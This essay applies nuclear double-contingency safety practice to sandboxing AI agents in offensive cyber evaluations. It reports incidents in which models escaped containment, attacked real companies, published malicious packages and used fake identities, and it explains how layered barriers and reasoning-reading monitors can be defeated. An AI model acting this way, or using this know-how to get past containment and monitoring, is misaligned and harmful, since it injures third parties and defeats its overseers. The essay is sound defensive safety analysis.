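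Most of what is public about these controls comes from OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint investigation, the agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of the safeguards. The description of the shared service is still fairly convincing, because it is unflattering to OpenAI and the outside investigators independently describe the message traffic through the service.

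OpenAI's conclusion is close to the double contingency principle. It wants "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, and has since added separate layers of network isolation. Its stated aim is that compromising one run or supporting service should not, by itself, give access to the internet. That is a better target than a number of layers, since the original set-up had several layers and did not meet it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. They may be right, particularly when a model searches for whatever its barriers have in common, but removing an obvious shared part is still worthwhile.

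### What would count as evidence

Nobody can prove that two controls have no common cause, because the list of possible causes is endless, but one credible example is enough to defeat a claim that they are independent. The best available evidence for independence is a thorough search that finds no shared cause, along with tests that would have exposed one if it existed.

Test staff can start looking for shared causes by listing everything each of the two controls needs in order to work, including the people who configure it and the facts those people take for granted. Anything on both lists is a possible shared cause of failure. In its reactor risk models, the NRC groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Test staff could check a sandbox and a firewall for the same similarities.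 If one engineer configures both from the same network diagram, an error in the diagram can defeat both, even if different companies wrote the software.

For a glovebox that holds uranium powder, NRC accepts a pair of controls, one that keeps water out and one that limits the mass. The first is an airtight design with a dry nitrogen atmosphere. The second is a written batch limit, backed by a computer that sounds an alarm if the total is too high. A power cut might stop both the nitrogen supply and the computer, so both controls depend partly on electricity. But the box would still be airtight, and the written limit would still apply. The plant could defend the pair by showing that this shared cause weakens both controls without removing either.

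Analysts should not use b to account for known connections. Ma and colleagues distinguish between redundant digital systems that fail from the same cause and a single digital failure that affects several components. They recommend modelling the second kind explicitly, as a dependency. OpenAI's package service is an example of the second kind. Giving the sandbox and the network block a shared fraction of 10 per cent would have been misleading, because the fraction was effectively 100 per cent on the path through the service.

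Testers can check the second control with the first switched off. Suppose each control should fail no more than once in a hundred attempts. If they are independent, both should fail together no more than once in 10,000. Testers watching the complete system would need about 30,000 attempts without a joint failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. With the first control disabled, about 300 attempts without a failure are enough to show that the second meets its own target.

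The shorter test, switching off a sandbox by hand, shows whether the network block works without it, but not whether something that breaks the sandbox would also break the block. Testers therefore need to disable the shared parts too. They could assume that an intruder controls each supporting service in turn, and have staff check with harmless traffic whether anything can still leave. They don't need to know of a flaw in the service to do this. At OpenAI, such a check before the evaluation should have shown that whoever controlled the package service could reach the internet.

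Controls that work on different principles are stronger evidence of independence than separate teams or different suppliers. Separating teams and suppliers removes some shared causes, but Knight and Leveson found common faults in programs written by people who had never met. A machine with no physical connection to the internet and a rule that blocks forbidden addresses are less likely to fail together than two address-blocking rules, provided that no single administrator account can undo both.

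Evidence that two controls are independent can go out of date even if neither control changes. Pipework at a Mayak plant originally kept organic solution out of tanks meant for water-based solution. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, later changes opened three routes between them. In December 1968, staff found organic solution rich in plutonium in one of the tanks and tried to remove it with improvised equipment. The solution went critical in the vessel they used, and the shift supervisor later died. OpenAI similarly warns that several apparently unrelated changes to a computer network can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. A claim that two controls are independent should therefore name the connections it relies on, so that anyone who changes one knows to recheck the claim.

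## What changes when the contained system looks for a way out

Plant engineers can treat most failures as accidents because uranium, such as the deposit in the Columbia scrubber, does not search for a way around controls. In an offensive cyber test, the model's task is to find weaknesses, and if the task is hard, the model may search for the combination of failures that defeats both controls. This is the strongest objection to applying the double contingency principle to these tests, and it means that parts of the principle do not hold for them.

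OpenAI first understood the July intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In its technical report, OpenAI warns that groups of agents find gaps "with machine speed and comprehensiveness", so a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment may be enough.

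### Accidents and searches

A second barrier multiplies the protection against accidents, but only adds to the protection against a system that can search for a way out one barrier at a time. Suppose each of two barriers has 100 places where something could get through, and only one of them is weak. A random disturbance that strikes one place in each barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting both weak points. A system that can tell when it has passed the first barrier needs at most 100 tries at each, or 200 in all. It faces the full 10,000 combinations only if it gets no sign of success until it has passed both.

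When the contained system looks for a way out, it becomes harder to call some failures "unlikely". Engineers can still estimate how often people leave connections open by mistake, because that rate has little to do with the model. But the frequency of accidents is almost no guide to the risk from an undiscovered software flaw. Ordinary users may run the software for years without trouble because none of them is looking for the flaw.

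The model's search for a way out weakens independence more. NRC's definition requires that neither failure make the other more likely, but a model that gets past one barrier has a reason to try the next and is better placed to do so. This links the two failures even if the barriers share no parts, staff or supplier. Inspecting the barriers will not reveal the link, and no fixed shared fraction can represent it, because it depends on how capable and persistent the model is.

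The ban on single points of failure still applies because it does not depend on a probability. If control of one service is enough to reach the internet, the design is wrong whether the service breaks by chance or an agent breaks it. The requirement for prompt repair also still applies, and probably matters more than in a plant. An agent that breaches one barrier can keep that access while it works on the second, so the probabilities of breaching each barrier can be multiplied only if somebody closes the first gap in time.

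The amount of searching can also change, unlike the properties of uranium. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to take part in the July exploits as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer. The rate of out-of-bounds probing rose during part of one training run behind the research model, and OpenAI had sometimes accidentally rewarded such probing. Testers can therefore reduce the pressure to search by checking that each task can be solved within its limits, although testing a model's full ability will always require some tasks that are very hard for it.

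Nuclear plants also contain people who look for easier ways to do their jobs, so the contrast with them is less sharp than it looks. Nobody at Tokaimura was trying to defeat the controls, but the controls were in the way of finishing an order, much as a sandbox can be in the way of an agent trying to capture the flag. An agent can try thousands of shortcuts in a day, though, while JCO changed its procedure only a few times in several years.

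### Barriers against intelligent opponents

Security engineers have always had to deal with opponents who search for weaknesses, and they still use multiple barriers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) recommended separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs one, because different people or programs can hold them. When they do, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. This principle is very close to double contingency, except that it also covers deception.

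Nuclear regulation deals with deliberate attack separately from criticality. Under 10 CFR 73.1, the NRC requires certain facilities to defend themselves against a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a facility must withstand, including their weapons, skills and possible help from an insider. The facility does not have to estimate how often such attackers will come. A test plan could likewise specify which abilities a barrier must withstand instead of estimating how rarely it will fail.

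Agents have to defeat several independent controls at the same time only if somebody notices when one fails and restores it before the next one fails. OpenAI draws on the same tradition when it argues that agents would have to get past all such controls simultaneously, which is optimistic. In July, its agents made progress over several days and kept what they had gained.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the security engineers' reply. Saltzer and Schroeder considered rating a mechanism by its work factor, the effort needed to defeat it, but thought this was often hard to estimate because an attacker may find a mistake in how it was built. Using a design basis threat requires knowing roughly what the attacker can do, which is what a dangerous capability experiment is meant to find out. A sandbox also has to give the model tools and let it work, whereas a bank can refuse to let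 a burglar in. OpenAI now advises assuming that models may attack the controls themselves, and adding further controls against that.

Security practice therefore supports using two barriers but does not quantify the protection they give. A tester can say that a model must defeat two separate mechanisms, and can show by testing that each holds when the other is down. But multiplying their failure rates does not give a valid estimate of the chance of escape.

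### When redundancy backfires

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued that adding layers of protection can make things worse, even though it seems prudent when the existing protection is uncertain. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he asked whether adding guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would make nuclear facilities more secure.

Adding protection can itself introduce a threat. Suppose one guard in a thousand would help an attacker. A site with one guard has a 0.1 per cent chance of employing such a person, and a site with thirty has a chance of about 3 per cent. If one insider can defeat the whole force, adding guards makes the site less secure. Sagan also warned that people may neglect a duty when they expect somebody else to perform it, and that organisations may take greater risks when they feel well protected.

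The package service at OpenAI resembles the guard who helps the attacker, since it existed partly for protection and became the way out. Every extra safety program that a model can reach may contain a flaw. A control that the model cannot send anything to, such as a missing cable, does not add this risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what may be a case of neglected duty in the company's own training. There were nominally two checks, automated monitors and human reviewers. The monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but the reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say why the reviewers did so. Sagan's explanation is one possibility, but frequent false alarms could also have led reviewers to dismiss valid flags.

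Greater risk-taking is easier to recognise. AISI had left out instructions to avoid real people because its models had alignment training, so confidence in one control led it to omit another. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports a related worry about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as both its best-aligned model to date and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained that skill and danger can rise together, as when people hire the most skilled mountain guides for the most dangerous climbs.

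Sagan's argument is a stronger objection to adding similar layers than to having two different ones. An organisation with a single barrier can also become complacent. Anthropic admits that before July it had largely relied on one layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. A test team should probably limit itself to a few controls it understands and give each one a named owner. It could then spend any remaining effort checking them.

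### The model's good conduct as a control

A model that recognised a real system and left it alone would be a very useful second control. Its restraint would share no software with the firewall and would apply on every path out of the sandbox. Anthropic, in its alignment assessment of September 2026, concludes that Claude should ultimately behave properly when other layers fail. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Both aims can be right, but they lead to different decisions about whether an engineer should count the model's conduct as one of two contingencies.

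The case for counting a model's restraint as a safeguard rests on models that held back. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack once it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same record, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 looks more promising. It attacked a company it knew to be real because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it did so much less often.

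Claude Mythos 5 responded far less to such evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's most serious incident in a simulation. In long runs, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. The clarifications stated or suggested that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

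After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 clarifications, it attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section of instructions not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

That instruction clearly worked, but not well enough to count as a contingency. It failed in 3 of 25 runs, or 12 per cent, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent. The test may also have been harsh, since testers would normally put such an instruction in the opening prompt, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary of its own notes. Even so, no criticality engineer would accept an operator who ignored a written prohibition 12 per cent of the time.

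A model's answers to questions are also poor evidence of what it will do. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models. A tester who quizzes a model about the rules before a run, as a plant might quiz a new operator, could therefore learn little even if every answer is correct.

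Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the attacks to motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task biases how a model interprets the evidence. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. In 90 per cent of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic has similar evidence from its own incident. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the results one at a time, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that was pursuing the flag.

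This is a serious weakness in a backup control. The model's judgement was worse when it had a task to finish, and in an offensive test it always has one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped in its own incident when the evidence became unambiguous, but a sandbox that has failed by accident is unlikely to provide evidence that clear.

In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine AISI runs in which Mythos 5 had acted out of scope. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. A plant relies on its operators to follow instructions and to report what they have done, and a model that deceives outsiders to finish a task may be unsuited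 to that role.

### Restraint that depends on the barrier

The AISI researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They then examined why models made no such attempt in the other runs.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
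| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

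The last column matters as much as the rates. If a model holds back because it cannot open an account or send an email, its restraint depends on the barrier and will disappear if the barrier fails. The experiment then has one control, even though the results list barrier and conduct separately. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything in 500 runs, but when the replay of AISI's incident placed it in an attack already under way, it often continued.

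Opus 5.5 has the best record in both tests. If the 300 runs were independent, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. It is harder to tell whether the newer Claude models behaved well because they suspected a test of their conduct. They raised that possibility far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment environments reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the change to training.

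Whether a test plan can rely on the improvement depends on how that dispute is resolved. If a model behaves well only when it suspects someone is examining its behaviour, its restraint could fail in an ordinary capability test with a hole in the sandbox, which is where the plan needs that restraint.

Good conduct in one model does not carry over to the next either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs the model's reasoning correctly identified the results of its actions as fabricated, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet. But the attacks still broke the terms of the exercise, and several models in real incidents concluded just as firmly, and wrongly, that they were in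 a simulation.

A model's conduct also depends on training that an outside tester cannot inspect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it was possible to cheat, and in simulations the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. During a freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic had flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its real training mix for various faults. In NRC's terms, a tester who relies on a model's restraint is using an undeclared control, because the developer could change that restraint without altering anything in the test.

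The most encouraging figure comes from OpenAI, which built an evaluation after the July intrusion to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. That tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and harness (the software through which a model uses its tools). Testers who have to switch off classifiers may still be able to keep suitable instructions in place.

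Even so, "can fall" means that a reduction of this size is possible, not guaranteed. The remaining failure rate also depends on the starting rate. If one run in ten would otherwise attack infrastructure, a hundredfold cut leaves one in a thousand, or about ten attacks in a programme of 10,000 runs. The figure also combines the effects of the instructions and the harness, and the harness may limit what the model is able to do. Any improvement due to the harness comes from an engineered control and isn't evidence of the model's restraint.

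On present evidence, a model's conduct can make an accident less likely but should not count as one of the two contingencies in an offensive test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the wider risks of its models, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and, separately, that catastrophic harm from such misalignment would probably be mitigated. A test plan needs an equivalent of the second argument that holds even if the first is wrong.

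### A second model as monitor

If testers cannot rely on the model under test, they may use another model to monitor it. The monitor can read thousands of steps as they happen, which no human team could do. Whether it counts as an independent control depends partly on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Had they picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both developer and architecture differed. Using a monitor from another company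 therefore protects against shared errors less than one might hope.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that as models become more capable, their mistakes overlap more than their accuracy would predict, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. This matters for the AISI replay study because Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results, including its own. That alone is unlikely to explain the large differences between models, but the low figure for Opus 5 deserves a little extra caution.

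Neither study measured how often a monitor misses an out-of-scope action when the other model has taken one, which is the rate that matters for double contingency. Agreement on exam answers is only a rough guide to that rate. Two models could make many of the same errors in chemistry and still disagree about whether a website is real.

Anthropic has more direct evidence, because it ran several monitors on the records of its three main incidents. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Another system, which screens the actions of coding agents, would have stopped two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run caught two but would have missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was a simulation.

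That miss could have happened without correlated errors. The monitor read an argument written by the model it was supposed to check, so the first model's mistake reached it directly, as if the second operator at NRC's glovebox checked the mass by asking the first operator what was inside. Anthropic found that an ordinary biased argument was enough to mislead the monitor, and a model that misled it on purpose would be an even harder case.

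The miss also shows why a monitor's average success rate can mislead. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of harmful runs in which the model admits that its target is real, and 50 per cent of those in which the model insists that it is in a simulation. Testers who measure it only on the first kind will expect it to miss one harmful run in a hundred, but it will miss about one in four if the two kinds are equally common in practice. Many runs contain no admission for a monitor to detect. In the AISI replays, explicit reasoning about real harm appeared in between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

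NRC's preference for controls on different parameters suggests a better arrangement. A monitor that sees only the model's actions and the testers' list of permitted targets can't be persuaded by the model's reasoning. An alarm on the network connection needs even less judgement, because it can sound whenever traffic leaves for an address outside the exercise, whatever the model believes about that address. The alarm could still fail if the address list is wrong or if traffic takes a route it doesn't cover, so testers would have to check both. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is still worth running alongside the alarm, since it may reveal a plan before any traffic leaves, but testers should not treat a lack of warnings from it as evidence that the sandbox is closed.

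## "Concurrent": how long a failed control goes unnoticed

The two failures in the double contingency principle can happen months apart, as long as the effect of the first lasts until the second occurs. For example, one control could break in March and still be broken when another breaks in September. A plant can reduce this risk by making failures rarer or by finding and repairing them sooner.

NRC asks that failures be detected and corrected promptly, with both steps together taking much less time than usually passes between failures. It accepts a pipe inside a second pipe if a probe in the gap between them quickly reveals a leak. It rejects a double-walled vessel, such as a heat exchanger of a type known to leak, if there is no way to detect a leak between the walls. The inner wall could have failed years ago without anyone knowing, leaving the outer wall as the only barrier.

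The best equipment signals its own failure. In another arrangement the NRC accepts, a plant lowers the enrichment of uranium solution in a tank, using flow meters and a stirrer to control the mixture. If these devices fail, the transfer stops automatically and an alarm sounds.

### How often failures overlap

A simple formula gives the value of finding failures sooner. Suppose two controls fail at random, at rates of λ1 and λ2 per year. Staff test both every T years and immediately repair any failure they find. A failure can begin at any point between two tests, so it lasts T/2 on average. The NRC makes the same assumption in its risk handbook for reactors, but adds repair time.

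The first control is therefore out of action for a fraction λ1T/2 of the time. The second fails λ2 times a year, so it fails during one of those periods about λ1λ2T/2 times a year. The opposite order is equally frequent. Adding the two gives the frequency of double failures, f:

f ≈ λ1 × λ2 × T

If each control fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, the results are:

| Interval between tests | Double failures per year | Average time between double failures |
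|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.01 | 100 years |
| One month | 0.0008 | 1,200 years |
| One week | 0.0002 | 5,200 years |
| One day | 0.00003 | 36,500 years |

The controls fail equally often in every row. Yearly tests arguably satisfy NRC's wording, since a year is much shorter than the ten years between failures, but they still allow a double failure once a century. In a scoring method NRC offers for accident sequences, an event must score −5 or lower to count as "highly unlikely", which corresponds to about one chance in 100,000 a year. At these failure rates, staff would have to test both controls about every nine hours to meet that threshold.

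The formula assumes that repairs take no time. If each repair takes R years and the process keeps running meanwhile, T becomes T + 2R. A plant that tests daily but waits a week for parts has about 0.0004 double failures a year, twice as many as one that tests weekly and repairs immediately. Stopping the process until the repair is finished avoids this increase.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, occur at a steady rate and are much less frequent than tests. Each test must find every failure and cause no new ones. Independence matters most. If 2 per cent of each control's failures come from a cause that disables both, the two controls fail together in this way 0.002 times a year, however often staff test. Testing daily instead of weekly then reduces the total only from about 0.0022 to 0.0020 times a year.

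Some controls are needed only after something else has failed. NRC's scoring method therefore separates how often an event happens from the probability that a control fails when needed. For an alarm that should detect a leak, the two failures are dangerous only if the alarm fails before the leak starts, because a working alarm would report the leak. The frequency is then half of f. This still depends on somebody testing the alarm, since a failed alarm looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing.

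### The leaking valve in Idaho

The Idaho Chemical Processing Plant had four ways to detect the fault that led to its criticality accident on 17 October 1978, and none of them was working. The plant recovered uranium from used reactor fuel. In one column, a solution of aluminium nitrate in water washed leftover fission products out of an organic solvent, while the uranium was supposed to stay in the solvent. This worked at the solution's normal concentration of 0.75 molar, but below 0.5 molar the solution began to remove uranium as well.

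According to McLaughlin and colleagues, a water valve on the tank where staff prepared this solution had been leaking for about a month. The leak eventually diluted the solution to about 0.08 molar.

| Means of detection | Why it did not reveal the leak |
|---|---|
| Density alarm on the preparation tank | It did not work |
| Density recorder and alarm on the tank that fed the column | They appeared on the plant's drawings, but nobody had installed them |
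| Chart recorder for the liquid level in the preparation tank | It ran out of paper on 29 September, and nobody replaced the paper until after the accident |
| Sampling before each transfer to the feed tank | Staff were using an out-of-date procedure that did not require it |

Even with paper in the recorder, staff might have missed the rise in level, because it was so slow that they would have had to compare several days of charts. They also failed to notice that they were transferring more solution than the preparation tank should have held. A feed sample from 27 September, twenty days before the accident, had a concentration of 0.47 molar, already below the threshold.

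The diluted solution carried uranium back to the previous column, where the solvent picked it up again and returned it. The uranium in the washing column rose from less than 1 kilogram to about 10. On the evening of the accident, an operator who was having trouble controlling the column lowered the pressure, which increased the flow between the columns. The uranium then probably built up faster, and the reaction grew sharply. A radiation alarm sounded at about 20:40, and everyone had left the building by 21:06. Thick shielding surrounded the process, and nobody received a significant dose.

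The plant's 1974 safety analysis identified dilution as a possible cause of criticality, but it was based on the wrong assumption that the flow of washing solution would also have to stop. An accident therefore seemed to require two changes in process conditions, when dilution alone was enough. The alarms and samples could not make a second change necessary, but they could have shortened the time that dilution continued. Any one of them, working properly, would probably have given staff days or weeks to close the valve.

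A fault can also come and go without anyone learning of it. At Windscale, the solvent that caused the 1970 accident had been in its vessel for several months, perhaps two years. McLaughlin and colleagues think that routine flushing with acid occasionally removed some of the solvent's plutonium, and that the plutonium then built up again. The plant may have approached criticality several times before the alarm sounded. The flushing reduced the danger by accident, so it left no record of a fault to investigate.

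### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's 2026 incidents began with a control that had failed before the tests started. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, left machines connected to the internet. Anthropic says neither company knew this until July. The models were told that they had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope.

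The first report, on 30 July, described unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which was the earliest.

| Model | Runs | What happened outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the run in August |
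| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's database | The public registry's own security system removed the package after about an hour |
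| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application and reached accounts unrelated to the test | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped |

Nobody noticed these actions as they happened. The registry removed the package, but the removal did not lead Anthropic to discover the open connection. Anthropic later tried to contact the first three organisations, and the two it reached had not detected anything either.

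The discovery began when OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic started reviewing its past runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the first three incidents on 24 July, informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. AI agents carried out this search and missed some records, including those of the fourth incident. Staff found these records in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation.

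At least six months therefore passed between the first known incident and the discovery of the open connection. Anthropic has not published a full history of the fault, so the machines may not have been connected the whole time. The company's system for finding the fault was weak. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of records after the runs had finished.

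A review the next day would have been too late for the run that caused the harm, but it could have protected the next one. According to Anthropic, the runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. That was long enough for a live monitor to raise an alarm and somebody to respond before the run ended.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew this judgement in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased and their conduct reckless. The revised account fits the meaning of "concurrent" better. The first failure was the open connection, which lasted for months. The second was the model's decision to attack a real system, which could happen at any point during that time.

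The formula for overlapping failures can badly understate the risk here, because it assumes that a second failure is unlikely before the next test. The UK AI Security Institute's models went out of scope in about 8 per cent of runs with internet access. If a developer made 100 such runs a day with a connection open by mistake, the first out-of-scope action would come after about 12 runs on average, or three hours. The chance of a full day without one would be about 1 in 4,000, so a daily check would almost certainly find the connection only after a model had gone out of scope.

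The check has to come before each run, while a configuration fault is still harmless. In most sandboxes this would be quick, since a program can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Such a check would probably have caught all four faults if the program had tested the machines the model was going to use. It would not catch a connection that a model opens during the run, as happened at OpenAI.

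### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report:

| Date | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages through the package service and reaching the internet when they should not have | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity, which responders traced to the ExploitGym test and the agents' messages | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
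| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new runs |
| 7 July | Repairs to the known faults were in place | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, unaware of its own part |
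| 19–20 July | The security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the breach |

The delay on 27 June had a different cause from those at Idaho and Anthropic. The alarm worked, and the responders correctly identified the test that had set it off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the decision to let the run continue as one of several missed chances. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

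The decision is easier to understand given that a test of offensive skill is supposed to produce suspicious activity, and a message between two agents is not in itself an attack. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the importance of the messages in early July. The internal team's observation in May could have helped them interpret the later alarm if it had reached them.

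Restarting on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents had taken over the package service, and they had closed the routes they knew about. Agents found another route within about a day. A longer pause might not have prevented this, because the new route depended on a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew of, but it would have helped if staff had used the time to ask what an agent could reach after taking over the service again.

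The Electrostal Machine Building Plant in Russia made a similar choice in 1965. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a vacuum system there that was supposed to stay free of uranium powder. The plant had begun handling more highly enriched uranium and wanted to add a third filter, but resumed production on 22 October before installing it. Afterwards, nobody took the required samples of the system's water. One of the two existing filters was missing and the other was loose, and investigators could not determine for how long. The system went critical twelve days after the restart.

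The effects of a control's failure also remain after the control is repaired, unless somebody removes them. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. The model mainly responsible for the July intrusion had trained while agents could use the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Rebuilding the service did not change what the model had learned. Under NRC's definition, the effect of the first failure has to end, and here part of that effect was in the model.

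### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI now monitors models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that it was safe to continue. This is close to nuclear practice, in which a plant has to show that a process will stay subcritical before operating it. However, "expected to pause" leaves room for exceptions, and OpenAI has not said who may grant one.

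The aftermath of the 1968 accident at Mayak shows why that matters. The alarm worked and everyone evacuated. The shift supervisor had the strongest reason to fix the problem. The radiation control supervisor, who was responsible for keeping him out, forbade him to re-enter the room, but the shift supervisor tricked him into leaving and went in alone. He apparently tried to move or empty the vessel, which set off a larger burst, and he died about a month later.

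Thirty minutes is much shorter than the 22 days between the alerts on 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI says its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. Half an hour for the notification and another half hour for the decision add up to an hour, which is about as long as the malicious package in Anthropic's test was online, and 15 systems installed it. When actions take effect at once, a person who decides whether to pause will often be too late.

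### Blocking an action and reporting it

Nuclear regulation separates controls that prevent a chain reaction from measures that limit the harm after one starts. The NRC requires prevention to be the primary protection. A plant that relies on shielding or evacuation to keep doses low has not met the subcriticality requirement, even if nobody would be hurt. A criticality alarm, which is covered by a separate standard (ANSI/ANS-8.3), is a measure that limits harm, so it cannot count as one of the two contingencies.

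Such alarms are still valuable. At Mayak in December 1965, a vessel went critical eleven times. The nearest operator left at the first alarm, and the rest of the staff evacuated as more alarms followed. McLaughlin and colleagues record no dose above 0.3 rem, less than a thousandth of what the 1968 supervisor received.

A monitor in an offensive cyber test can serve either purpose, depending on what it detects and how quickly it acts. If it reports that a model has broken into a real company, it resembles a criticality alarm. Staff can stop the run, warn the victim and limit the damage, but the accident has already happened. If the monitor reports an open connection before the model uses it, it resembles the density alarm that was missing at Idaho, and staff may have time to prevent the accident. A monitor that automatically blocks the forbidden action does not depend on anyone responding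 in time.

Anthropic has built a monitor of the last kind, which it describes as a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

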